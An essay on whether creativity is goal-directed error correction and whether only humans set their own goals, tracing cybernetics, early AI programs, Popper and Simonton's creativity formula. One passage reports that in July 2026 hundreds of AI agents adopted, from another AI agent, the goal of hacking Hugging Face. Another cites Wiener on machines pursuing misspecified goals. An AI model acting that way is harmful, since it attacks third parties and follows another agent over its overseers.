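# Trial and Error, Goals and Machine Autonomy: Whether Creativity Is Error Correction, and Whether Only Humans Set Their Own Goals

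## The two claims and the words they use

Psychologists usually define creativity as making things that are both new and valuable. In the 1940s, engineers and physiologists began to describe purposeful behaviour as correcting errors through feedback. Since then, two claims have recurred in the debate over how people create and whether machines could. The first is that human problem-solving and innovation consist of guessing and then correcting the guesses toward a goal. The second is that humans can adopt new goals, while machines only pursue goals that someone else gives them.

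The two claims fit together less well than they first seem to. Suppose that all innovation is correction toward a goal. If a person arrives at a new goal by correcting guesses toward an older one, then the new goal serves the old one, and her case looks much more like the machine's. If she arrives at it in some other way, then part of human innovation is not error correction. How well the claims fit depends largely on what counts as a goal and what it takes to set one.

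### Creative work as error correction

The argument for the first claim has five steps.

1. Creative work proceeds by trials. A person produces a sketch, a hypothesis or a melody and looks at how it came out.
2. Most trials fail.
3. To call a trial a failure takes a standard that the trial falls short of.
4. A standard of that kind is a goal.
5. So creative work is error correction directed at a goal.

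Steps 1 and 2 are fairly well supported. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay on what it would take to build a thinking machine, the physicist Deutsch points out that any ability based on guessing needs some way to correct the guesses, because there are always more ways of being wrong than of being right. He adds that a procedure for weighing guesses is not enough. Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, can choose among existing guesses but cannot produce a new one. This matters for step 5. If error correction means changing an attempt because it falls short of a standard, somebody still has to come up with the first attempt, and the conclusion leaves this out.

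Step 3 is close to a truism, and the usual definition of creativity seems to support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), psychologists often define "valuable" as useful, or as appropriate to the task at hand, and a task implies a standard. The same entry describes a dissent by the philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird. They imagine an elaborate new torture device that kills its victims too quickly to make them suffer much, and they think it may be creative even though it fails as a torture device. The example doesn't refute Step 3, since the inventor had a standard that the device failed to meet. But if Hills and Bird are right, the device was creative before anyone corrected anything, which is a problem for a theory that locates creativity in error correction.

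The disputed step is the fourth, from "standard" to "goal". If a goal is a state or standard by which an agent's attempts count as better or worse, step 4 follows almost automatically. The difficulty is then with "directed" in step 5, because a standard can rule attempts out without giving them a direction. A letter-writer strikes out misspelt words, for example, but doesn't write the letter in order to spell correctly. A standard can also form after an attempt, as when a pianist hits a wrong chord, likes it, and only then has something to measure the next chord against. For the work to be directed, the standard has to be the maker's own, and she has to hold it while she makes the attempts.

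Psychologists have a narrower definition that includes this. They define a goal as a mental representation of something in the future that the organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) borrow this definition from Elliot and Fryer in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. With the broad definition, the argument is safe but amounts to little more than the observation that creative people reject some of their own work. The narrow one makes it an interesting claim about what guides a maker, but step 4 then needs evidence. Deutsch's essay supports the first two steps well, but he disagrees here because he holds that people create and modify their objectives during the search itself.

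Another problem concerns how much the maker knows. Berys Gaut, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, argues that someone acting creatively must at the outset be partly ignorant of the end, the means, or both. Ignorance of the means doesn't threaten the argument, because the purpose of trials is to find the means. Ignorance of the end is harder to accommodate. A defender can reply that goals may be vague. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what it means to be in control of anything, counts as goals an artist's wish to make a "good" piece of art and a mathematician's wish to prove a theorem when she does not yet know which theorem it will be. People do talk about their aims this way, but the vaguer the goal, the less it helps the maker tell her errors from her successes, which is the purpose it serves in step 3.

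### Machines and the goals people give them

The second argument needs two more terms. An assigned goal is one that someone other than the agent fixed. An adopted goal is one that the agent took up without anyone giving it. The argument then runs:

1. Humans can adopt new goals.
2. Machines pursue only assigned goals.
3. An agent is autonomous only if it can set its own goals.
4. So machines are not autonomous.

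Engineers will object to step 3 because they use the word "autonomous" differently. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, distinguishes two uses. In robotics, a system is autonomous if it can operate without human guidance (operational autonomy). A self-driving car chooses its own course through traffic, but people have already given it the goal of carrying its passengers safely and efficiently to their destination. Philosophers since Kant have generally meant the stronger capacity to decide one's own goal or principle of action, which Totschnig calls full autonomy. Other papers make the same distinction in different terms. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "weak" and "strong" autonomy, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reserves the highest of three levels for AI that can develop its own objectives. So the argument, if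 it works, shows only that machines lack full autonomy, and a machine without it could still act for days unsupervised.

Step 2 can be a claim about today's machines or about every machine that anyone could build. In *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?*, the cognitive scientist McClelland makes the first claim. He credits great breakthroughs to humans who set their own long-term goals, and he sees a remaining gap between such people and current artificial systems. This claim covers only the machines of its time, and a single counterexample would overturn it. A survey of existing products could not establish the universal claim, which needs an argument about what machines are.

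One can accept the report and reject the universal claim. Totschnig argues that a fully autonomous AI is possible in principle, but says he does not mean that anyone can create one today. Deutsch takes a similar position, using chess as an example. He writes that programmers have improved chess engines by confining them ever more narrowly to lines of play likely to end in checkmate, a goal the engine cannot change. An artificial general intelligence, meaning a program that could think as people do, might learn to win at chess and then choose not to, or decide mid-game to play for the most interesting continuation, or invent a new game.

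Even in the philosophical sense of autonomy, people can disagree about how much freedom an agent needs over its goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal in order to achieve another goal. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) imagines a system whose fixed final goal is the good of humanity. The system makes paper clips until it judges that the world has enough, then switches to making another useful object. She doubts that such a system has only weak autonomy and expects that many lay people would call it fully autonomous.

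Readers tend to accept Step 1 without question, but it deserves the same scrutiny. A child takes her language and many of her ambitions from other people, and she did not choose to feel hunger. If a goal counts as assigned whenever it comes from outside the agent, people adopt very few goals. If endorsing a goal on reflection is enough to adopt it, people pass more easily, but the test no longer excludes machines merely because their goals began with a programmer.

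### Reward functions, language models and agents

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, and a reward function scores what it does. Colas and colleagues write the score as R(s, a, s′) for a program that takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. Training adjusts the program to raise its total score over time, often with later rewards counting for less. Engineers usually write the reward function, but in *Math for AI Safety* the mathematician Levine (2026) warns against assuming that the trained program will seek the reward as its own goal, because it often does not, especially when the conditions of use differ from those of training. So although the reward function looks like the purest case of an assigned goal, reading it is not enough to know what the trained program pursues.

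A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Given a passage, it produces a probability for each possible continuation. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. An AI agent is a system that can pursue a goal independently. The first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, as Levine notes, while their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long projects.

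Saying that an agent has a "goal" here need not imply that it has feelings or wishes. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI as setting goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious, and they treat companies the same way.

A recent case shows why "assigned" needs a careful definition. Levine reports that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had supplied the goal. The case contradicts the claim that machines pursue only the goals humans give them. For the hundreds of agents that joined in, it is compatible with the weaker claim that a machine's goals always come from outside it. It leaves open where the agent that supplied the goal got it.

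Goals in AI also differ in form. Dennis distinguishes maximising a quantity, such as the number of paper clips, from reaching a particular state of the world, such as having enough paper clips. A system with the second kind of goal can finish, and then it needs something else to do. Programs in this tradition can select which goal to work on, but she knew of no widely agreed method for adding new goals to the ones they choose from.

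### Four things that "setting one's own goal" can mean

*Choosing a subgoal* is the least demanding. The agent keeps its goal and chooses a step toward it, as when a programmer fixing a bug first writes a test that reproduces the bug. Machines already do this. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists breaking complex goals into subgoals among the abilities of advanced agents. If setting a goal meant only this, step 2 of the second argument would be false of machines now in use.

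An agent may also be *choosing among offered goals*, where someone else has drawn up the list. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. On each turn of the main phase, the player picked one of six potions as the goal and then tried to find the right sequence of ingredients. People gradually explored and learned, and they differed in the goals they chose. Most of the models either kept exploiting a single solution or performed surprisingly badly. The study shows that people and models choose differently among offered goals, but it cannot show whether either could think of a goal that wasn't on the list, because players could only pick from the six.

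*Inventing a goal* means coming up with one that was not already on a list. Colas and colleagues say that in standard reinforcement learning with many goals, engineers define the whole set in advance. They use the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for learning programs that generate and select the goals they practise on. Deutsch's imagined player who makes up a new game would also be inventing a goal. An invented goal may still serve an older one. A child who makes up a game to get through a long car journey has a new goal, but it serves the child's existing wish to be less bored.

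The most demanding sense is *revising a final goal*, which means giving up or altering something the agent pursued for its own sake. A soldier who comes to believe that all war is wrong and spends the rest of his life working for peace may be an example. Totschnig's full autonomy concerns this ability. The other three senses don't guarantee it, because an agent could choose subgoals, pick freely among the options it is given and invent games without being able to revise its final goal.

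Evidence about people or machines often concerns only one of the four, and writers on both sides are apt to draw conclusions about another.

### The potter

A potter sits down to throw a tall vase. Halfway up, the wall slumps. She looks at the low, wide shape on the wheel, opens it out further and makes a bowl.

One way to describe this is as error correction from start to finish. Her deeper aim all along was to make a good pot, and the vase was an instrumental goal, her first guess at one. When the wall slumped, she learned that the guess would not work with this clay. She then chose a new subgoal, the bowl, which met the standard she had hoped the vase would meet.

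On the other description, she changed her goal. She wanted a tall vase, and by that standard a bowl is a worse result than a slightly crooked vase. Correcting the error would have meant starting again with fresh clay. Instead she adopted a new standard, by which the slumped wall was a promising start. She worked by trial and error before and after the switch, but the switch itself did not correct a failed bowl, because she had not yet tried to make one. Potters have long made bowls, so on this description she either chose from the existing goals of her craft or, if she had wanted the vase for its own sake, revised a final goal.

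Both descriptions fit every movement of her hands. It would help to know, for example, whether a customer had ordered a vase, or whether she would have been just as happy to start with a bowl. These facts may not end the argument, since a defender of the first description can reply that a changed goal always serves some deeper one.

If a program controlled the wheel and its engineers had trained it with a reward for tall vases, one would expect it to start again. If they had rewarded it for pots that sell, it might well turn the slumped vase into a bowl, and it would be natural to attribute the switch to that training rather than to a new goal. Anyone who thinks the potter does have a new goal must find a difference between her and the program other than what they do with the clay.

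## 1943 to 1960: purpose as feedback, and problem solving as search

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed that an animal or machine acts purposefully when it uses its distance from a goal to correct what it does. This implies that a machine at a potter's wheel could have a purpose in the same sense as the potter. The idea came partly out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Rosenblueth, a physiologist, had worked with Walter Cannon, who studied how the body keeps quantities such as its temperature steady and called this homeostasis.

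The three men called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They did not think all machines qualify. A clock serves its designer's purpose and a gun can serve its owner's, but the clock's hands are not moving toward a final condition, and nothing in the gun works toward the target. They argued that a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself.

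### Steering by error

Take a simplified torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship's propellers.

1. A sensor receives sound from the ship.
2. The mechanism compares the direction of the sound with the direction in which the torpedo points. The difference is the error.
3. The mechanism turns the rudder to reduce the error.
4. The torpedo and the ship both move, which changes the sound at the sensor, and the cycle starts again.

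Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error. Positive feedback adds to the signal and corrects nothing.

Such a loop can fail if its corrections are too large. Suppose the torpedo points 40 degrees to one side of the ship, and each correction turns it by *k* times the error. Each cycle then multiplies the error by (1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.5, the error shrinks from 40 degrees to 20, 10 and 5. If *k* is 1.5, the torpedo swings past the target each time, but the error still shrinks, from 40 to −20, 10 and −5. If *k* is 2.5, the error grows from 40 to −60, 90 and −135. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this last pattern in a light-seeking machine that overshoots its target, and in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely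 until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

Fast movements fit the theory less well. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for any signal to return and correct the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are compatible only if the signals from the goal can arrive before the strike, while the snake is aiming.

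Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow placed people and machines on one scale. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, so it must predict one path. A person throwing a stone at a moving target must predict two paths, the target's and the stone's. They speculated that humans might differ from other mammals in being able to make predictions of much higher order. They had so far found no difference in kind between organisms and machines.

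In their account of voluntary action, a person who picks up a glass of water selects a purpose, not a series of muscle contractions. Feedback explains how that purpose controls her arm, but not how she selected it. Living Control Systems, a publisher of work on the control theory of behaviour, similarly complains that the cybernetic account still did not clearly explain where purpose comes from.

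In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, McCulloch recalled Cannon's partial answer, that demands on a system can change its target value. In a fever, for instance, the body maintains a higher temperature than usual. One loop can therefore set the target of another, but the first loop also has a target, and its origin still has to be explained.

### Taylor's objections

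The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the theory in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, which also printed a reply and his rejoinder. He thought the definition was too broad, because nearly everything ends up in some definite relation to something else. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve reaches a final condition in a definite relation to another event, but nobody would say it was trying to. Adding that an observer "may" interpret the behaviour as goal-directed did not help, since observers can interpret almost anything that way.

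Taylor also thought the definition left too much out, because people look for things that do not exist. An alchemist could spend his life searching for the philosopher's stone without ever receiving a signal from it to correct his course.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. Their main defence was that scientists can fruitfully study people only by methods that also suit machines. They argued that if observable behaviour justifies calling an animal purposeful, the same behaviour justifies calling a machine purposeful. Taylor answered that purposeful behaviour also requires a desire for something and a perhaps tacit belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He added that an agent can know his purpose without watching his own behaviour.

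The objection about missing objects holds against the theory as first stated, but an engineer can repair the theory by treating the goal as a stored setting or representation, which does not have to exist anywhere else. A thermostat keeps comparing the room's temperature with its setting even if the boiler is too weak ever to reach that setting. The repair conflicts with Rosenblueth and Wiener's aim of defining purpose from outside, without looking at an object's internal organisation. It also brings their definition closer to the psychologists' narrow one, which requires a mental representation.

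Taylor's point about self-knowledge is harder to answer by proposing a better torpedo. Self-knowledge does distinguish people from torpedoes, but people can be mistaken about why they did something, and it would be odd to conclude that their behaviour had no purpose in those cases.

### The homeostat

The designer of a torpedo decides in advance which way the rudder should turn for a given error. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a machine that could find such a rule by itself. He built one in the late 1940s, called it the homeostat, and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

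The homeostat has four identical units, each with a magnet that swings on a pivot and carries a needle. When a needle moves away from its central position, its unit sends out a current proportional to the deviation. Every unit receives currents from all four, including its own, and these currents push its needle. The connection settings determine how strongly each current pushes and in which direction. With some settings, the needles return to the centre after a disturbance, but with others, each movement reinforces the next and the needles run to the ends of their range.

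So far this is ordinary feedback, which may or may not be stable. Ashby added a second mechanism, a stepping switch in each unit. If a unit's needle strays beyond fixed limits, its switch moves to a new position and changes the unit's connections. Ashby took the values at the different positions from a table of random numbers. The machine then runs for a few seconds. If the needle is still outside its limits, the switch steps again, and if all the needles stay inside, the switches stop. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, so the machine has 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 possible settings.

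Ashby tested the machine by, for example, reversing a connection or joining two of the magnets so that they had to move together. The old settings no longer worked, the needles ran out of bounds, and the switches stepped until the machine was stable again. He called this ability ultrastability.

The homeostat's random steps are a simple case of blind variation, on which the psychologist Donald Campbell based a theory of creative thought in 1960. A torpedo's error has a size and a direction, which show how to correct its course, whereas a homeostat needle beyond its limit shows only that the present setting has failed. The homeostat can still reach a solution that Ashby did not choose and could not have named beforehand.

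But Ashby did choose what counted as a solution, because he set the limits for the homeostat's needles. He compared the needles to what he called an animal's essential variables, quantities such as body temperature that must stay within certain bounds for the animal to survive. Heredity largely fixes those bounds, and the animal does not choose them either.

A designer could add a third mechanism to the homeostat that changes the limits at random. The mechanism would need some sign that a set of limits was bad, and whoever supplied that sign would again have fixed the standard. People do seem able to override bodily limits. A hunger striker lets her body move toward a dangerous state for a political aim, which the homeostat cannot do. Survival is therefore not the standard behind everything she does, although she may be acting on some other standard that she did not choose either.

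### The General Problem Solver

Random trials are of little use when very few of the possibilities work. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon illustrated this with a safe in *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1958). The safe has ten dials with a hundred positions each, so it has 100¹⁰ combinations, a 1 followed by twenty zeros. A burglar who tries them blindly will need about half that many attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, he needs only about fifty attempts per dial, or about five hundred altogether, because each click gives him feedback about part of the solution. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that people depend on such clues to solve problems, and on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success.

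They wrote a computer program, the General Problem Solver, to test the idea. A user gives it a starting object, a target object, and a set of operators, which are permitted ways of changing one object into another. The program also has a table that links each kind of difference between objects to the operators that might reduce it. In a procedure called means-ends analysis, the program finds a difference between the current object and the target, looks up an operator for that difference, applies the operator, and compares again.

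In one of their examples, from symbolic logic, the program has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

1. In the starting expression R comes first, and in the target it comes last. For a difference in position, the table lists a rule that lets the two sides of an "and" change places. The program applies it and gets "(if not P, then Q) and R".
2. R is now in the right place, but the part in brackets has an "if … then" where the target has an "or". Another rule allows the program to replace "if not P, then Q" with "P or Q". The result is "(P or Q) and R".
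3. P and Q are in the wrong order. The two sides of an "or" may also change places, which gives "(Q or P) and R".
4. The program finds no remaining difference and stops.

When an operator would help but does not fit the current expression, the program takes on the subgoal of changing the expression until the operator fits. The General Problem Solver can therefore set its own goals in the least demanding sense. Its method is also related to the torpedo's, since a difference from the target governs each move. The torpedo has no equivalent of the table, which assigns one operator to a difference in position and another to a difference in connective.

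In the same 1958 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon claimed that creative activity is a special class of problem solving. They did not say that all problem solving is creative. It deserves the name, they wrote, to the extent that it meets one or more of these conditions:

- The product is new and valuable, either to the thinker or to the culture.
- The thinking is unconventional, in that it requires the thinker to modify or reject ideas that people had accepted.
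- The thinking takes strong motivation and persistence, over a long time or at high intensity.
- The problem was vague at first, so that part of the task was to formulate it.

The logic exercise meets none of these in any interesting way, but that doesn't refute their claim that creative people use the same kinds of process on harder problems. They thought the way to show this was to build a mechanism that behaves as creative people do and then state the principles on which it works.

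The last condition is more difficult for them. Means-ends analysis starts with a target, because without one there is no difference to reduce. Someone who is still working out what the problem is does not yet have such a target. Newell, Shaw and Simon could answer that formulating a problem is itself a problem, and that she judges her formulations by some further standard, such as whether they make progress possible. That may be so, but the General Problem Solver offers no evidence for it, because its users stated every problem before it began.

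### Whose goals does a machine have?

People had been arguing for a century before these programs about whether machines can originate anything. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

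The mathematician Alan Turing replied to two versions of her objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The first was that machines never do anything really new, and he asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from what teachers had taught them. The second was that machines never surprise anyone, and he answered that they often surprised him. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, and he expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it.

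Turing's answers deal with originality better than with goals, because a calculation can surprise the person who ordered it and still serve only her purpose. But his remark about teachers also applies to goals, since a pupil's ambitions may have come from what others taught him.

Ten years later, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He had been less worried in 1952, when he wrote that the dangers of the machine were those of human stupidity in material form, not of "an independent will" (quoted in Samuel, 1981, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*).

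Wiener's main evidence in 1960 was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing program gives each possible move a score. Engineers choose features, such as pieces gained or mobility, and give each a weight. The score is *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …, where each *f* is a feature and each *w* is its weight, and the program makes the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews earlier games and changes the weights to those that best match games won rather than lost. According to Wiener, such a program could clearly outplay its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, though it was clumsy in the endgame. He concluded that it showed originality and had escaped the fully effective control of its maker.

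Wiener warned that machines act faster than people can understand them. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. In another, officers train a machine on a war game whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, and the machine wins on points but the country does not survive. If people cannot intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

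No machine in these examples acquires a final goal of its own. The owner and the officers assign the goals and describe them badly.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published what he called a refutation in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will and repeated the claim Wiener had rejected, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", malfunctions aside. He argued that the programmer specifies both the intentions a machine seems to have and the rules by which it derives any subsidiary ones. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe in magic, or else to believe that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as the machine's. His claim covered every possible machine, since he said elsewhere in the reply that the gap between carrying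 out human wishes and having a will must logically always remain.

He was right about his own program. It could come to assign a high value to a formation he had never thought of, but only because that formation was associated with winning, which he had made the standard. By changing the weights, the program revised its instrumental goals, but it could not change the goal of winning.

A machine can aim at something its programmer does not intend. The factory owner never wanted a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, even though that result follows from his instructions. Wiener's fears can therefore be justified even if Samuel is right that no machine has a will. Learning also makes it harder to say what a programmer has "put in". The weights in the checkers program depended on the games it had played, including its opponents' moves, which Samuel did not choose.

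Samuel's argument looks weaker when applied to a person. Someone might say that a person's intentions either come from her genes and upbringing or are subsidiary ones that she derives from those, using habits of thought that her genes and upbringing also gave her. By Samuel's reasoning, she has no will either. He saw that his argument might lead to this conclusion and treated it as absurd, but in that passage he gives no reason to think that human action is any less mechanical than a machine's.

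Samuel Butler had already made the comparison in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Wiener mentions Butler's prediction that machines might come to dominate mankind. In the chapter *The Machines* (Standard Ebooks edition), a fictional writer considers the view that a steam engine has no free will but its driver does. The writer admits that the driver can stop the engine whenever he wants, but says he can want to only at points other people have set for him, or when something blocks the line. The driver obeys his employers because they provide food and warmth, and the engine also stops working if nobody feeds it. The writer grants that the driver is conscious of his wants and the engine does not seem to be, but he expects that difference to be temporary.

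Even if some of this is wrong, Samuel overlooked the possibility that the human will is both real and mechanical. If it is, having outside causes does not rule out having a will, and Samuel needs another reason to deny that machines have one.

He could have pointed out that programmers have intentions and genes do not. It therefore makes sense to attribute a machine's aims to its programmer, but a person's aims cannot belong to her genes. Parents do have intentions for their children, though, and a daughter raised to run the family firm may want to run it because her parents wanted her to. Most people would still call the ambition hers if, as an adult, she could examine it and give it up. Her case suggests that where a goal came from matters less than whether the agent can later revise it. Most adults pass that test, and the checkers program fails it. A critic may insist that she must also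 have chosen the standards by which she examines her ambition, but this demand leads to a regress that people cannot escape either.

Samuel allowed one apparent exception to his argument: the "neural net" machines that some engineers were planning, whose internal connections their builders might not know. He thought the nets of his day were far too small to be a threat, but that practical machines of this kind would need a closer look than he or Wiener had been able to give them.

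## 1960 to 2022: creativity as variation and selection

In 1960, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people find new ideas by trying things without knowing which will work and keeping what does, much as Ashby's homeostat finds a stable setting. He called this blind variation and selective retention. In a passage that Gary Cziko quotes in *Universal Selection Theory*, he described the process as fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge".

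According to Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain argued in 1855 that invention depends so heavily on chance that the only hope is to make more experiments. Campbell also drew on the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote about the role of accident in discovery, and on the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who suspected that ideas combine blindly and unconsciously.

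### Trying without knowing

Campbell's process needs ways to produce variants, select among them and keep the successful ones. Simonton, a psychologist who became the theory's best-known advocate, treats the poet Elizabeth Bishop's drafts of "One Art" as a pure example of this process. Bishop left more than a dozen heavily marked drafts of the 19-line poem. She produced variants by writing down words, phrases and whole lines, selected among them by striking some out, and kept the rest by carrying them into the next draft.

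In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton quotes two things that Campbell meant by "blind". First, the variants do not depend on the conditions in which they occur. Second, a correct trial is no more likely to come at one point in the series than at another, and no more likely than any particular wrong trial. A search can be blind without being random, as when a burglar works through the combinations of a safe in numerical order.

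Campbell also denied that a new trial corrects the previous one or uses the direction of its error. Like the homeostat and unlike the torpedo, his thinker corrects errors by replacing her attempts rather than adjusting them.

People can sometimes tell that they are getting closer to a solution as they search. Campbell answered that in such cases a blind search takes place at some other level. With the faulty safe described by Newell, Shaw and Simon, for example, the burglar still tries the numbers on each dial without knowing which one will make it click. Campbell's critics have doubted that all creative thinking works this way.

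### New problems out of old ones

The philosopher Karl Popper, whose ideas Deutsch later applied to thinking machines, had a similar theory of how science grows. Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, summed it up in a schema:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem and TT is a tentative theory to solve it. EE is error elimination, in which people criticise the theory or test it by experiment. P₂ is the new problem that usually results.

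Popper applied the schema to living things as well as to science. If P₁ is the problem of producing offspring, a species may solve it so well that parents and young begin to suffocate one another. Overcrowding is then P₂, which the organisms may solve by scattering their offspring.

The schema ends in a new problem, and Popper wrote that the decisive question about any theory is how well it solves its own problem. Each round of correction therefore has its own standard. More offspring are better by the standard of P₁, but once overcrowding is the problem, more offspring in the same place are worse.

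Truth is more useful for rejecting scientific theories than for choosing problems. This is a difficulty for the view that innovation is correction toward a goal and that in science the goal is always truth. Popper did call truth a regulative idea, an ideal by which people criticise their theories. But in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) also imagines a computer that prints a series of books of logarithms to fifty decimal places. The figures may all be correct, and perhaps nobody will ever look at many of them. When criticism turns up several new problems, he recommends following up the most novel and interesting ones, a different and much vaguer standard than truth.

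The new problems need not serve the old purpose either. Popper argues that people invented the counting numbers, and that the primes and the difference between odd and even numbers followed without anyone intending them. These led to problems that no one set out to create, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Popper thought that aims grow in a similar way, through a kind of feedback, partly from earlier aims and partly from results that nobody aimed at. For example, an animal pushes through undergrowth to reach water, others use the same track because it is easier, and eventually there is a path that none of them planned.

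This bears on whether a new goal must serve an older one. On Popper's account, a goal can arise from pursuing another goal without being a means to it. A shepherd who learns to count her sheep may then become curious about primes, which do not help her count sheep. One could say that she is satisfying an older wish to understand things, but that would require evidence that she had this wish before she had numbers to wonder about. Popper offers no evidence on this point. His schema describes how problems follow from one another, not how a particular person comes to care about one of them.

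### A formula for creativity

Campbell never defined creativity, and he described blindness only loosely. Simonton tried to repair this by giving every idea three numbers between 0 and 1, all of them from the point of view of the person who has the idea:

- *p* is the initial probability that she will come up with it. An idea that occurs to her at once has a *p* of 1.
- *u* is its utility, or how useful it finally turns out to be. Simonton suggests measuring this as the share of the relevant criteria that the idea meets.
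- *v* is her prior knowledge of that utility. If she has no idea whether it will work, *v* is 0, and if she is certain, and right, *v* is 1.

An idea is sighted, the opposite of blind, to the extent that it comes to mind readily, works, and comes from someone who already knew that it would work:

*s* = *p* × *u* × *v*

It is creative to the extent that it is original, useful and surprising:

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

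Here (1 − *p*) measures originality and (1 − *v*) measures surprise. The formula multiplies the three factors, so an idea that scores zero on any of them is not creative. A bank safe made of soap bubbles, for instance, is original but not creative, because it is useless.

Simonton illustrates his numbers with a classic experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. A person has to tie together two cords that hang from a ceiling, using objects in the room, but the cords are too far apart for her to hold one and reach the other. She could lengthen one cord with a piece of flex, or she could tie a pair of pliers to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. Suppose nearly everyone thinks of the flex first and knows it will work, while few people think of the pliers and those who do are far from sure the idea will work. The two ideas compare as follows, using invented but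 plausible numbers.

| Idea | *p* | *u* | *v* | Sightedness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen a cord | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Swing the pliers | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The two scores do not always move in opposite directions. A useless idea gets zero for both, and an idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 gets 0.25 for both.

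Both ideas in the table have a utility of 1 because they tie the cords together, as the experimenter demanded. If he had also forbidden people to attach anything to the cords, *u* would fall to 0 for both ideas, and the pliers idea would no longer be creative at all, even though the person thought of it in the same way. So *u* is undefined until somebody has a standard. Art needs one too, and there it is the artist's own judgement of beauty or meaning. Simonton acknowledges this when he writes that the theory presupposes only that people have criteria for selecting among possible pieces of knowledge.

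The formula has no term for where the criteria came from or for what happens when they change. In his later paper he measures utility when the maker settles on the finished product. The potter whose vase slumped therefore gets a high score for her bowl, because it was not what she first had in mind and it turned out well. She gets the same score whether she adopted a new goal or only found another way to make a good pot.

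When a scientist confidently makes a prediction from a well-established theory and the prediction fails, *p* is near 1 and both *u* and *v* are near 0 in Simonton's terms. He calls this problem finding, and Popper would say that a new problem has emerged. Its creativity score under the formula is close to zero, even though the task has changed.

Simonton meant his numbers to describe what goes on in a person's head. Applying them to the homeostat gives a stable setting an oddly high creativity score of almost 1, because any particular setting is very improbable, a stable one fully meets Ashby's limits, and the machine has no information beforehand about which settings are stable. One could exclude the homeostat because it has no expectations for a result to surprise, but that objection is based on a view about minds, not on how the machine searches. The case also shows that an agent can score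 very highly without setting a goal.

### How blind are creative guesses?

Much of the argument over Campbell's theory has been about the word "blind". Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, found that people used it in three ways.

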